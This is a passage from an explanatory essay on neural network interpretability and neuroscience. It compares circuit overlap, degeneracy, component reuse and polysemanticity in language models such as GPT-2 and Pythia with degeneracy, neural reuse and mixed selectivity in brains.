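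They attribute low-overlap circuits to "high-dimensional superposition", but the proof requires only that contributions be additive. It involves no features and no assumption that their directions overlap. It would also apply to a network with a separate perpendicular direction for every feature, so it does not connect this result to superposition.

The proof also has to assume that the circuits agree with the full model, because counting can show only that two circuits agree with each other. It counts only one connection for each head and MLP block, which for GPT-2 Small gives 156 connections and at most $2^{156}$ circuits. A test that records one number for each of 200 prompts has $2^{200}$ possible results even if each number is rounded to one of two values. That is more than the number of circuits, so counting doesn't guarantee that any two circuits match. Matches may still be common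 if a connection has similar effects on many prompts, but that similarity would then explain them more than the counting does.

### Rare and common words

Searches can also find different circuits without a penalty. Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the task the same and changed only how common the words were. Each prompt had five words, a target word, ten other words, and then the first five words again, and the model had to predict the target. The words came from one of four frequency bands in the training data, or from a mixture of all four. The researchers ran three searches for each of the five conditions in each of five Pythia models, which had 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and found 75 circuits.

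In every model, two circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than two from different bands, which suggested that the circuits were specialised. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this by starting with the connections common to all five conditions and adding those found in only one. Specialised connections should help mainly with the condition they came from, but these improved accuracy on the other conditions by 81 to 97 per cent as much as on their own. In the largest model, the gains were 73 percentage points on the other conditions and 76 on their own.

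In every model above 70 million parameters, a core of connections found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. Patching activations from a prompt in one frequency band into a prompt in another made these models produce the first prompt's target word at least 94 per cent of the time. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this phantom specialization, meaning that the circuits differ in structure but not detectably in what they do.

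The choice of test can hide this. In the largest model, keeping only the connections common to all five conditions (an edge-level test) gave about 12 per cent accuracy. Keeping every outgoing connection of the same components (a source-level test) gave about 97 per cent. The source-level score mostly reflects connections that the search left out, so it can't show whether the selected ones are sufficient.

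### A network with two known routes

Finding no specialisation would mean little if these methods could not detect specialisation. To check that they could, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. After one cue, the model had to find where the last word had appeared earlier in the prompt and copy the word that followed it there. After another cue, it had to ignore the rest of the prompt and give the answer it had memorised for the last word.

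Seven of the networks learned both rules. In six of these, ablating attention heads impaired copying but not memory, and ablating MLP blocks impaired memory but not copying, so these networks used different parts for the two rules. The circuit searches found this difference. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.79 on average, and circuits for different rules by 0.21. Connections specific to one rule did not help with the other.

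The control makes the result for word frequency much more convincing, although it doesn't show that the method would detect subtler differences in a pretrained model. In a smaller experiment on choosing "is" or "are", connections specific to one frequency band also helped almost as much on the other bands.

### Circuits that disagree

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) reached a different conclusion by varying the analysis. For the name task in GPT-2 Small, Mahale tried 15,840 combinations of search objective, type of ablation, corrupt prompt, scoring method, size threshold, prompt wording and random sample. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit. The median overlap between two circuits was 4 per cent.

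The circuits also disagreed about individual prompts. On average, two of them were both right or both wrong 60 per cent of the time. Some of this agreement is luck, which Cohen's kappa corrects for:

$$\kappa=\frac{\text{observed agreement}-\text{agreement expected by chance}}{1-\text{agreement expected by chance}} .$$

Kappa was only 0.015, where 1 is perfect agreement. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not interchangeable and that phantom specialization therefore can't explain their differences.

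But many of these circuits barely do the task. Average accuracy ranged from 51 to 95 per cent depending on the circuit's size, and a third of the circuits had only ten connections. Two unrelated circuits with 51 per cent accuracy would agree about half the time by chance, and a circuit that fails at the task is not an alternative way of doing it. Differences in size also limit how much the circuits can overlap. Over a quarter of them had 10,000 connections, and a circuit of that size can overlap with a ten-connection circuit by at most 0.1 per cent.

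Kappa stayed below 0.05 even among the largest circuits, so low accuracy alone doesn't explain their differences. Still, Mahale's results don't contradict those of Bayat Makou and colleagues, who used one method with fixed settings and whose circuits kept most of each model's accuracy. In models with more than 70 million parameters, pairs of these circuits agreed on 78 to 93 per cent of prompts.

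### Three sources of variation

Bayat Makou and colleagues distinguish three reasons why searches may return different circuits. One is unstable extraction, where a small change in the search changes which connections it keeps. Chen and colleagues found, for example, that one standard method returned different circuits when they changed only the order in which it examined the heads in a layer.

Researchers can also find several circuits for one task because a single mechanism can contain several sufficient subgraphs. Suppose a head passes a name to four later heads, and any two of those are enough to produce the answer. There are six possible pairs, so six different circuits suffice, although all use the same method.

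The remaining possibility is degeneracy in the model itself, meaning it has independent pathways for the task. To demonstrate this, researchers would have to show that the model can still perform the task when either pathway is removed but not when both are, as in version 3 of the invented network, and that the pathways are not duplicates.

| Result | Unstable extraction | Several sufficient subgraphs | Degeneracy in the model |
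|---|---|---|---|
| Méloux and colleagues: 85 circuits for XOR | no, they tested every circuit | yes | possible |
| Chen and colleagues: name circuits with little overlap | yes | yes | not shown, since removing one circuit stops the task |
| Bayat Makou and colleagues: circuits for rare and common words | yes | yes | possible |
| Mahale: circuits from different settings | yes | unclear, since many circuits fail at the task | not shown |

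Although Bayat Makou and colleagues call their own finding circuit degeneracy, they accept that it doesn't establish degeneracy in the model itself.

### The Clock and the Pizza

Separately trained networks might use different algorithms even if each uses only one. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small networks to add numbers from 0 to 58 and give the remainder after division by 59. Most of the networks they describe placed the numbers around circles, but seemed to use the circles in two ways.

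An ordinary clock shows the difference. Ten o'clock plus three hours is one o'clock. The Clock algorithm adds the angles of 10 and 3, which are 300° and 90°, and gets 390°, the same direction as 30°, where the 1 is. The Pizza algorithm instead takes the point halfway between 10 and 3, which lies inside the circle in the direction 15°, half the angle of the answer. In general, with $\theta_a$ and $\theta_b$ for the two angles, the midpoint is

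$$\cos\!\left(\frac{\theta_a-\theta_b}{2}\right)\left(\cos\frac{\theta_a+\theta_b}{2},\ \sin\frac{\theta_a+\theta_b}{2}\right).$$

When the first factor is negative, the midpoint lies on the opposite side of the centre but on the same line, and that line identifies the answer.

The Pizza algorithm fails when the two numbers are opposite each other on the clock. For example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, the centre of the clock, although their sums differ. The network reduces this problem by using several circles with the numbers in different orders. A Pizza network got 32.8 per cent of sums right with one circle and 91.4 per cent with three. No single circle is sufficient, so these parallel copies of the algorithm are not degenerate alternatives.

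The two algorithms also predict different scores for a possible answer $c$. With $w=2\pi k/59$, where the whole number $k$ sets the order of the numbers on a circle, the scores are

$$Q_{\text{Clock}}=\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big),\qquad Q_{\text{Pizza}}=\left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big).$$

The right answer's score depends on the distance between $a$ and $b$ only in the Pizza algorithm. Zhong and colleagues measured how much of the spread in this score remained when they compared only sums with the same distance. The proportion was 0.17 in a network with fixed attention and 0.85 in an ordinary transformer. They concluded that the first network used the Pizza algorithm and the second used the Clock algorithm, which requires multiplication that ordinary attention can provide.

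If they are right, this is degeneracy across systems. But Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, re-examined trained networks published by Zhong and colleagues. They found the same representation in both types. They grouped neurons that respond to the same circle and looked at their inputs before the ReLU. In both types these formed a flat disc, as expected from adding two points on a circle. They conclude that both types use the same algorithm and that the Clock does not arise naturally in practice.

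*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also finds a common algorithm, in which each group of neurons narrows down the possible answers and the groups together identify one. This description is coarser than Zhong and colleagues', so two networks could match it and still differ in their details. A shared disc alone doesn't explain why the networks' scores depend so differently on the distance between the numbers.

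Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues did find a different shape in another kind of network, which receives the two numbers side by side instead of added together. Its neurons formed a torus, the surface of a ring, which takes four dimensions instead of the disc's two. This is clearer evidence of different representations than of different algorithms in networks trained separately on the same task, because adding the two numbers' coordinates turns the torus into the disc.

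## Reuse, degeneracy and mixed selectivity in the brain

Neuroscientists described degeneracy and reuse in brains before anyone looked for them in language models. Most of their evidence is about whole brain regions or differences between individuals, and much less is about what single neurons respond to.

### Synonyms in the genetic code

In *Degeneracy and complexity in biological systems* (2001), Edelman and Gally define degeneracy as the ability of structurally different elements to perform the same function or yield the same output. The genetic code is a standard example. It has 64 three-letter codons but only 20 amino acids to specify, so different codons often specify the same amino acid. For example, UCU, UCC, UCA and UCG all stand for serine (Ozkirli, Herzog and Jastrzębowska, *Computational complexity as a potential limitation on brain–behaviour mapping*, 2025), so a mutation in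 the last letter of any of them leaves the protein unchanged.

Edelman and Gally add that degenerate elements may perform different functions in other contexts. For example, two brain areas might both be able to support reading, although only one also helps to recognise faces. This is why Ptak, Doganci and Bourgeois (2021), in *From Action to Cognition*, call degeneracy a fundamental premise of theories in which the brain reuses old circuits for new purposes. Reuse and degeneracy may often occur together in brains, but either can hold without the other, as in the invented network. The genetic code, for example, is degenerate even though each codon normally specifies only one amino acid.

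### Twenty million model lobsters

Crabs and lobsters filter their food with a rhythmic movement of the stomach, controlled by a small group of neurons called the stomatogastric ganglion. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, asked how precisely the properties of these neurons have to be set. Their simulated network had three model cells, which have to fire in a fixed order, and seven synapses between them. They combined 150 sets of cells with 135,000 sets of synapse strengths, which gave

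$$150\times135{,}000=20{,}250{,}000$$

networks. About 4 million of these (20 per cent) produced a recognisable version of the rhythm, and about 450,000 (2.2 per cent) also met stricter criteria based on recordings from real animals. Some networks had almost indistinguishable rhythms despite very different cells and synapses.

Kelso counts rhythm-generating circuits like this one as examples of degeneracy. The degeneracy is across systems, since each simulated network has one setting and stands for one possible animal. Prinz and colleagues concluded that real animals could differ considerably in these properties and still behave normally. The result doesn't mean that a single lobster has 450,000 ways to produce the rhythm or could switch to another after an injury.

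The simulated networks also have the same three types of cell and the same layout of possible synapses. They are degenerate if differences in synaptic strength count as differences in structure, but they may still produce the rhythm by the same mechanism. Finding out whether they do would require a comparison like the one Zhong and colleagues attempted for the Clock and the Pizza.

### Patients who keep an ability

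Price and Friston (2002) explain in *Degeneracy and cognitive anatomy* why the usual methods of neuroscience can miss degeneracy within a person. Suppose either of two brain systems, A or B, is enough for reading. If healthy people use both at once, a brain scan shows both as active, just as it would if reading required both. If some people use A and others use B, their averaged scans may also show both. Studying patients doesn't solve the problem, because someone who has lost only A can still read and so has no deficit to explain.

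Price and Friston therefore recommend going back and forth between the two methods:

1. Scan healthy people to find the areas that are active when they read.
2. Find a patient who can still read despite damage to one of these areas, which shows that the area isn't necessary.
3. Scan this patient to see which areas are active now.
4. Look for patients with damage to those areas too.

If a person can still read after damage to A alone or B alone, but not after damage to both, then A and B are alternatives. Sajid, Parr and colleagues call this effect superadditive in *Degeneracy and Redundancy in Active Inference* (2020), because the combined damage does more harm than the sum of the separate effects. Gong and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small when they removed its mover and backup heads together.

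A patient who can read without A may have had both systems before the injury, which would be degeneracy within one person. Or the patient may have relied on B all along, in which case A and B are alternatives only across people. A scan from before the injury could help distinguish these cases, but few patients will have had one.

The brain may instead have had no second system before the injury and reorganised itself afterwards. De Wit and Matheson doubt this, because healthy tissue that took over a new job should get worse at its old one, and they found almost no reports of such losses. Their argument is suggestive but not decisive, since doctors may not have tested for small losses in unrelated abilities. Timing is also evidence, because slow relearning might explain an ability that returns over several years but not one that was never lost. Ablation experiments on artificial networks rule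 out reorganisation, because the network's weights stay the same after the ablation.

Studies of healthy people also provide examples. The working-memory case in the table comes from Ozkirli and colleagues, and the others come from de Wit and Matheson.

| Ability | Finding | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Simple arithmetic | Native speakers of Chinese and of English did equally well, but one group used mainly language areas and the other visual and premotor areas | between people |
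| Language | People with normal language differ in which side of the brain and which regions they use | between people |
| Working memory | People with different strategies use different regions for the same task | between people |
| Reading braille | Several different neural substrates can support it | within one person |

Most of these cases compare people, as the lobster model compares animals, but a difference between people can hide degeneracy within each person. Ozkirli and colleagues cite a study in which the same person often used different strategies on different tests of working memory. Someone who can choose between two strategies may have two systems available, even if a given test shows only one.

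### A different mathematical definition

Sajid and colleagues, who include Price and Friston, define both degeneracy and redundancy in terms of beliefs. Let $P(s)$ be the probability that a brain gives to a possible cause $s$ before an observation, and $Q(s)$ the probability that it gives to this cause afterwards. In bits, the definitions are

$$\text{degeneracy}=-\sum_s Q(s)\log_2 Q(s),\qquad \text{redundancy}=\sum_s Q(s)\log_2\frac{Q(s)}{P(s)} .$$

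Their example is lifting a cup, which a person can do with either hand. If we know only that the cup was lifted, each hand has a probability of one half, and the degeneracy is 1 bit. If we then learn that it was the right hand, the degeneracy falls to 0, and the redundancy depends on what we expected beforehand. It is 1 bit if both hands had seemed equally likely, but only 0.15 bits if we had been 90 per cent sure of the right.

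Redundancy in this sense is how much a belief changes when the brain revises it, and is unrelated to duplicate parts. Degeneracy is uncertainty about causes, so it depends on what the brain has just observed, even if the brain has two circuits that are each sufficient for a task. These quantities may be useful in theories of perception, but they can't replace a count of the circuits that survive an ablation test.

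### The many uses of Broca's area

Damage to Broca's area, a region in the left frontal lobe, is linked to loss of speech. The area is also active when people prepare movements, put actions in order, recognise or imitate other people's actions, imagine human movement and listen to music. *Neural reuse* (Anderson, 2010) uses this example to introduce a general theory that the brain often puts existing circuits to new uses without giving up the old ones.

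The theory depends on a distinction between the operation a region performs, which Anderson calls its working, and what the brain uses that operation for, such as language or music. In a commentary published with the article, the philosopher Vincent Bergeron cites a proposal that Broca's area detects rule-based patterns in events that unfold over time. Sentences, melodies and sequences of actions all contain such patterns, so a single operation could serve all three. Macaque monkeys have a corresponding area but no language, and if the proposal is right, that area should perform the same operation on sequences of actions.

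A region that performs one operation in several tasks is a case of component reuse, like the mover heads in GPT-2 that copy both names and colours. Anderson's main evidence that regions have many uses is a survey of 1,469 brain-imaging experiments in 11 domains, such as vision, emotion and reasoning. When he divided the cortex into 66 regions, the average region was active in nine domains. When he used almost 1,000 smaller regions, the average was still more than four. The experimenters had subtracted the activity during a control task, so the overlap shouldn't merely reflect what most tasks require, such as looking at a screen.

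### Whether the operation stays the same

The survey shows that tasks share regions, but not that a region does the same thing in each task. Anderson argues indirectly that each region performs a fixed operation. Long connections between brain regions take a lot of resources to maintain. If every small region could do almost anything, each ability should have evolved to use regions that are close together. Instead, language, which evolved recently, uses the most widely scattered regions of any domain studied. Anderson concludes that each region must be limited in what it can do, so a new ability has to use suitable regions wherever they are. This is a reasonable argument for limits, but as Anderson acknowledges, a limited region could still perform more than one operation.

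If different tasks use the same regions, the tasks should differ in how those regions work together. To test this, Anderson and Penner-Wilger (2012), in *Neural Reuse in the Evolution and Development of the Brain*, treated two regions as connected if they were active together more often than chance would predict. They then measured the overlap between each pair of networks for ten domains as twice the number of shared parts divided by the total number of parts in the two networks.

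| | Regions | Connections |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap between domains | 0.60 | 0.09 |
| Overlap between random networks of the same size | 0.50 | 0.14 |

Different domains therefore share more regions than chance would predict, but fewer connections. The circuits in GPT-2 Small likewise overlapped more in their components than in their connections. But random networks already share half their regions, so only a small part of the overlap needs explaining. The connections are also statistical and needn't correspond to nerve fibres.

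Other findings suggest that what a region does can change. De Wit and Matheson describe an experiment in which people watched videos and looked for either humans or vehicles. The responses of almost every region of the cortex shifted towards the category people were looking for. In another study, sighted people wore blindfolds and trained in braille for five days. Stimulating their visual cortex with magnetic pulses then showed that it had become causally involved in touch.

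De Wit and Matheson cite the braille study as evidence of both reuse, because the visual cortex had gained a second use, and degeneracy, because people had gained a second way to read by touch. Neither conclusion shows that the visual cortex does the same thing for touch as for sight. It may analyse spatial patterns in both cases, which would be component reuse, or training may have changed its operation, which would be only a physical overlap.

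A broad enough description will make almost any two operations look the same, which makes it hard to identify an operation from a list of uses. The link between fingers and numbers is an example. Electrical stimulation of one site in the left angular gyrus, a region towards the back of the brain, disrupted both calculation and people's awareness of their fingers. To find what the two abilities might share, Anderson and Penner-Wilger examined another region linked to both, in the left precentral gyrus. They searched a database of 2,603 imaging studies and found 80 tasks that activated it. Besides tasks with numbers or fingers, these included generating items in a category, suppressing a response and remembering the order of items.

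They identified ordered storage as one requirement that such tasks share. *The relation between finger gnosis and mathematical ability* (2013) compares an operation of this kind to a software component that programmers reuse in later programs with quite different purposes. The search is a sensible way to form a hypothesis. But with 80 varied tasks, one can probably find some description that fits most of them, so the hypothesis needs to predict the results of tasks that weren't in the database.

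Anderson points out that the comparison with software is limited, because a computer can run several copies of a component at once, whereas the brain has to use the same physical circuit each time. Two tasks that need the circuit at the same moment should therefore interfere. For example, people who silently repeat a phone number to remember it do worse if they have to speak at the same time. Anderson suggests that such conflicts are usually rare, since an organism seldom faces all its problems at once. Similarly, superposition is workable when features are sparse, because few of them are active at once.

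### From a region to its neurons

Anderson uses "circuit" more or less interchangeably with "small neural region". The human cortex has about 16 billion neurons, so even if it were divided into 1,000 regions, each would average about 16 million. Functional brain imaging measures changes in blood oxygen, which reflect the combined activity of many neurons, so it can't show directly whether two tasks use the same neurons in a region.

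An invented region with four neurons shows the problem. The table gives the activity of each neuron during speech and music.

| Arrangement | Task | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate populations | speech | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| | music | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Shared neurons | speech | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| | music | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

A scan that measures only a region's total activity gives the same result whether two tasks use the same neurons or separate populations. If the populations are separate, each neuron responds in only one task, and the tasks share the region only because the populations are close together. Similarly, unrelated tasks in a language model can use the same MLP block but different neurons in it.

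Even if speech and music activate the same neurons, the region may contain no polysemantic neurons. If all four detect rule-based sequences, each responds to a single feature that speech and music share. A polysemantic neuron would have to respond to something in speech and something unrelated in music. A region's activity in many tasks is therefore not evidence that it contains polysemantic neurons.

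In another commentary on Anderson's article, the psychologist Bruce Bridgeman makes this inference from regions to smaller elements. He concludes that neural reuse implies a distributed code, in which elements work in combination. Such a code can represent many things with few elements. Sixteen bits have more than 64,000 states, and ten on-off neurons could store 1,000 names. This capacity is a good reason for a brain to use a distributed code, but reuse of a region doesn't imply one, because the region could contain separate populations of neurons, each with a different use.

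Broca's area may be an example. *Beyond Broca's and Wernicke's* (2023), a review for brain surgeons, describes a theory that the region contains two areas, one that processes grammar and one that contributes to working memory and cognitive control in many kinds of task. Fedorenko, Duncan and Kanwisher (2012) found evidence for this in *Language-Selective and Domain-General Regions Lie Side by Side within Broca's Area*. They located the areas separately in each person instead of averaging across brains. One area responded more to sentences than to lists of invented words, but hardly responded to difficult tasks without language. A neighbouring area responded more to the invented words than to sentences, and also responded to difficult tasks in general.

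The position of these areas varies from person to person, so averaging over many brains can blur them into one region that seems to perform all their functions. This weakens Broca's area as an example of reuse, because some of its uses may belong to different areas. Some reuse remains, since the second area still responds in many kinds of task, but we can again ask whether these tasks use the same neurons within this smaller area.

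The review also questions how much speech depends on Broca's area. In a study of stroke survivors, lasting speech problems depended on damage to a nearby bundle of nerve fibres, whether or not Broca's area was damaged. When surgeons remove tissue from Broca's area, any resulting speech problems tend to improve within about a month. Another system may be able to take over, which would be degeneracy, or the area may never have been necessary for producing speech. The kind of scans Price and Friston recommend could help decide between these explanations.

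### Neurons that respond to combinations

Research on the brain mostly concerns reuse and degeneracy rather than the responses of single neurons to several features. The main exception comes from recordings of single neurons, which don't require an inference from regions. In mixed selectivity, one neuron responds to a combination of several task variables. Rigotti, Barak and colleagues (2013) studied this in *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*.

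They analysed recordings of 237 neurons in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys that had learned a memory task. A monkey saw two different objects, one after the other, from a set of four. After a delay, it faced one of two tests. In the recognition test, it saw another sequence and had to indicate whether this matched the first. In the recall test, it had to look at the two original objects in the right order. Four possible first objects, three possible second objects and two types of test gave $4\times3\times2=24$ conditions.

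Many of the neurons responded to mixtures of these variables. One might respond strongly to a particular first object, but only before a recall test. Researchers looking for neurons with a clear function had often ignored these, because no single variable explains their activity.

To see why the mixtures can be useful, take two variables $a$ and $b$, each either 0 or 1, and write a neuron's activity as

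$$r=c_0+c_1a+c_2b+c_3ab .$$

If $c_3$ is 0, the neuron has at most linear mixed selectivity, because its response only adds the separate effects of $a$ and $b$. Otherwise, its response to one variable depends on the other, and its mixed selectivity is nonlinear.

A later neuron can add up the activity of a large population of such neurons, with suitable weights, and fire if the sum exceeds a threshold. There are four combinations of $a$ and $b$, so there are 16 possible rules for when the later neuron should fire. If every $c_3$ is 0, it can implement only 14 of them, all except XOR and its opposite. If some neurons in the population have nonlinear mixed selectivity, it can implement all 16. For XOR, it can compute $a+b-2ab$, which is 1 when exactly one variable is 1, and 0 otherwise.

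One can describe the same advantage in terms of dimensions. When $c_3$ is 0, three numbers determine how a neuron responds to all four combinations, so the population's activity has at most three dimensions, however many neurons there are. A nonzero $c_3$ raises the maximum to four, one for each combination.

The difference is larger in the monkeys' task. If the neurons only added up the effects of the variables, their activity could have at most eight dimensions: one for the baseline, three for the first object, three for the second and one for the type of test. With nonlinear mixed selectivity, the maximum is 24, one for each condition. Rigotti and colleagues estimated that the recorded activity came close to this maximum. Ignoring noise, a later neuron could then follow any of

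$$2^{24}=16{,}777{,}216$$

rules for sorting the 24 conditions into two groups.

Later neurons do more than add up their inputs, but a simple readout is still an advantage. Scientists generally consider information more usable if a linear decoder can extract it, as Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) explain in *Use and usability*. At the other extreme, Ozkirli and colleagues imagine an animal with 60 neurons whose joint pattern determines which limb it lifts, although no smaller group of them reveals anything about the choice. Anyone trying to read this code would face $2^{60}$ possible patterns.

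The monkeys' behaviour suggests that the extra dimensions matter. When a monkey made a mistake, its neural activity had fewer dimensions but still carried information about which objects the monkey had seen. Perhaps the monkey could not combine this information as the test required. This is only a correlation, however, and a lapse of attention could have caused both the mistake and the change in activity.

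### Why this is different from superposition

Superposition fits many features into fewer dimensions, whereas mixed selectivity spreads a few variables over more dimensions than they would otherwise need. The monkeys' task had three variables and 24 conditions, and the researchers recorded 237 neurons, so a shortage of neurons doesn't explain why single neurons responded to several variables.

Superposition and mixed selectivity also differ in what happens when several features are present together. In superposition, the features interfere with each other, so they have to be sparse. In the monkeys' task, every trial had a first object, a second object and a type of test, and the neurons' responses to particular combinations of these gave the activity its extra dimensions.

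A brain could use both mixed selectivity and superposition, since a realistic environment contains far more combinations than a brain has neurons. But mixed selectivity in a neuron is not by itself evidence of superposition.

Whether these neurons are polysemantic depends partly on how one describes them. A neuron that fires only for a particular first object before a recall test responds to one compound property, like unit 5 in the invented network, which detects French and a date together. A neuron that responds to one object before either test, and to another only before recognition, is harder to describe as having a single feature, so it is closer to being polysemantic. But the monkeys had learned a task that required combining exactly these variables. The features of a clearly polysemantic neuron, such as "prime factors" and "International Coven", have no such connection.

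## How interpretability writing runs the three relations together

Interpretability papers often treat "mixed selectivity" and "polysemanticity" as equivalent, though it is debatable whether the monkeys' neurons with mixed selectivity are polysemantic. These papers also use "reuse" and "degeneracy" in several senses. Most of this imprecision does little harm to the arguments it appears in, but it can mislead readers who apply a sentence in another context.

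### Polysemanticity and mixed selectivity

Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) state in a footnote to *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* that mixed selectivity is the neuroscientific name for polysemanticity. Yet they describe polysemantic neurons as responding to seemingly unrelated things. One of their examples, a neuron in InceptionV1, responds to dog noses and metal poles, and another, in GPT-2 Medium, responds to commas in lists, adjectives such as "small" and "tired", and some prepositions. The variables in the monkeys' task were not unrelated in this way.

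An example from the same paper shows why this matters. Neuron A responds to cat ears, car wheels and clock faces, and neuron B responds to dog noses, dumbbells and car wheels. A later neuron detects cars by firing only when A and B are both active. If A and B each send 1 and the car neuron needs a total of 2, a car wheel makes it fire and a cat ear alone doesn't. But a picture of a cat beside a dumbbell also gives 2, so the network detects a car that isn't there. It can tolerate this error only if the combination is rare, whereas in the monkeys' task responses to combinations were useful.

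The paper's main argument is that directions are an incomplete description of a network. Multiplying all the activations in a layer by a constant leaves their direction unchanged but can switch later neurons on or off. Black and colleagues therefore propose describing activation space by regions, called polytopes, within which the same neurons are on. This argument doesn't depend on the footnote, but someone who took the footnote literally might cite recordings of mixed selectivity as evidence that brains use superposition.

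Sharkey and colleagues also apply the word "polysemantic" to brains. They write that single neurons "seem to respond to multiple kinds of features" in both artificial and biological networks. They cite four neuroscience papers for the biological case, including the monkey study. That study fits their wording, which doesn't require the features to be unrelated.

They use these findings to argue that single neurons are not the natural units of a network. Mixed selectivity supports this argument as well as polysemanticity does, because in either case no single variable explains a neuron's activity. The argument is therefore sound, although the monkey study doesn't show that unrelated features share neurons in the brain.

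The loose definition in the review by Barez and colleagues does more harm. It requires a neuron's two concepts only to be distinct, not unrelated. For example, if zeroing neuron 8409 in Llama-3.1-8B changed answers about both months and hours, the neuron would count as polysemantic. But it responds to the last digit of the total in both cases, so it is an example of reuse.

Barez and colleagues take polysemanticity as a reason to look for units of explanation other than neurons. This would be bad advice for the addition neurons, because they are fairly easy to understand once one knows which operation they perform. A better definition of polysemanticity would exclude concepts that a neuron treats in the same way.

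*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024) contrasts computing in superposition with monosemantic computation, in which each feature has its own neuron. It correctly points out that a network computing in superposition must have neurons that help represent more than one feature. But the contrast omits networks that have enough neurons and still mix their features, such as the one with two features rotated by 45 degrees. The omission doesn't affect the paper's main results, which concern the minimum number of neurons needed to compute in superposition. It would matter to anyone who inferred superposition from polysemantic neurons.

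### Circuit polysemy

Kisako and colleagues counted the connections that pairs of circuits share and tested each circuit on the other tasks. They explain that "circuit polysemy" may let one task's circuit support another task even when the two circuits share few connections.

There is good reason to measure both the overlap between two circuits and how well each does on the other's task. Suppose two circuits each have 100 connections and share 10. Their overlap is $10/190$, or about 5 per cent. But if those 10 connections carry most of the information that determines the answer, each circuit may do fairly well on the other's task.

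The word "polysemy" suggests that a circuit has several unrelated meanings, as "bank" does. The test can't show this, because it transfers only the list of connections from one task to a second, and all the activations come from prompts for the second task. A high score shows that the listed connections carry useful information in the second task, but not that they carry the same kind of information in both. The connections are reused if they pass on whichever word matters most in each task, but the overlap is only physical if they carry digits in one task and whether a noun is singular or plural in the other.

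Kisako and colleagues' conclusion that arithmetic and language use largely separate circuits doesn't depend on which of these is true, because shared connections count against it whatever those connections carry. They also suggest that the shared connections may be general-purpose routes through the network, and warn that a low overlap doesn't prove that two circuits are independent. "Shared connections" would be a safer name for what they measured, since it leaves open whether the connections do the same thing in both circuits.

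### Coalitions and alternative circuits

Queloz and Beckmann argue that language models are "polyphonic", meaning that many parallel mechanisms of varying reliability contribute to each output. In their introduction, they write that one part of a model may contribute to "several different representations or tasks". This phrase combines polysemanticity with reuse, but that doesn't affect their argument, which is about many mechanisms contributing to one behaviour.

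They distinguish two ways a computation can be polyphonic. It is compositionally polyphonic if it requires several contributions. It is realisationally polyphonic if more than one circuit can perform it, so another can take over when one is suppressed. In version 2 of the invented network, task 1 needs both unit 1 and unit 2, which form a coalition. In version 3, unit 5 is an alternative to that coalition.

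The main example given of a coalition is how Anthropic's model Claude adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimates that the sum is about 92, another determines that it ends in 5, and together they give 95. Neither pathway could replace the other, so they are not degenerate alternatives.

A later footnote blurs the distinction by comparing polyphony as a whole to degeneracy in the brain, although only realisational polyphony fits the comparison. The footnote also mentions graceful degradation, citing evidence that language models perform only modestly worse when researchers remove sizeable blocks of layers. This could happen because other layers take over or because the removed layers contributed little.

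The evidence for alternative circuits is also weaker than the evidence for coalitions. Queloz and Beckmann rely mainly on the low-overlap circuits that Chen and colleagues found for the name task. But when Chen and colleagues removed one of these circuits, the model could no longer do the task. The backup heads are better evidence that a model can replace a missing part, but Queloz and Beckmann treat them as pathways within a single circuit. The heads also look more like imperfect duplicates than a different method.

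This affects some of their conclusions more than others. They warn that a model may still have a reliable way to do a task when a known reliable circuit is inactive. This warning remains reasonable because it requires only that a second circuit could exist. They also warn against dismissing an answer because a crude rule of thumb contributed to it, and the addition example directly supports this. But their claim that models are pervasively polyphonic is much better supported for coalitions than for alternative circuits.

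### Several meanings of "reuse"

Li and Subramani use "reuse" in two senses in one paper. Their measure Reuse@P measures how consistent a task's circuit is across prompts, counting only components that appear in at least P per cent of the prompts' circuits. With EAP-IG, Reuse@85 averaged 60.8 per cent for circuits of heads and blocks, and Reuse@100 averaged 38.5 per cent. For circuits of neurons, even Reuse@75 was below 2 per cent. All these figures come from comparing prompts within one task, but in the paper's discussion "reuse" means that many tasks use the same computation.

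Reuse across prompts and reuse across tasks can each occur without the other. If a model had a separate circuit for every task and used the whole circuit on every prompt for that task, its Reuse@100 would be 100 per cent, although no component served two tasks. An addition neuron that matters only for totals ending in 3 would appear in about a tenth of the circuits for addition. It would contribute almost nothing to Reuse@50, even if the model also used it for months, weekdays and hours.

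The double meaning doesn't undermine the paper's conclusions, because Li and Subramani measure overlap between tasks separately, but it could lead readers to misinterpret some results. For example, when Li and Subramani followed the model OLMo-2-1B through training, reuse peaked within the first 32 billion tokens and then declined. The decline shows that the circuits for different prompts within a task became less alike, but readers could mistake it for evidence that tasks came to share fewer components.

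Queloz and Beckmann use "reuse" in yet another sense when they describe a search that penalises "the reuse of connections". Here it means that a later search selects the same connections as an earlier one. This describes the researchers' procedure, and the network itself may not use those connections for more than one task.

In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo and colleagues propose to test "neural reuse" by checking whether two tasks use the same circuit. They conclude that the 78 per cent overlap between the name and colour circuits "supports the idea of general-purpose reuse". Here they infer reuse from physical overlap alone. Their full case is stronger, because they also examined what the shared heads do and found that the mover heads copy words in both tasks.

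Merullo and colleagues use the phrase "neural reuse", which comes from theories of the brain, where it often includes a claim about the order in which uses arose. In Anderson's theory, a circuit that already has one use acquires another. Merullo and colleagues don't show that GPT-2 learned to copy names before it learned to copy colours, and their argument doesn't require this. Researchers could test the claim about order by examining versions of a model saved during training.

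Mohapatra and Bassett are more careful, because they treat a list of shared heads as the starting point for investigating what the heads do in each task.

### Several meanings of "degeneracy"

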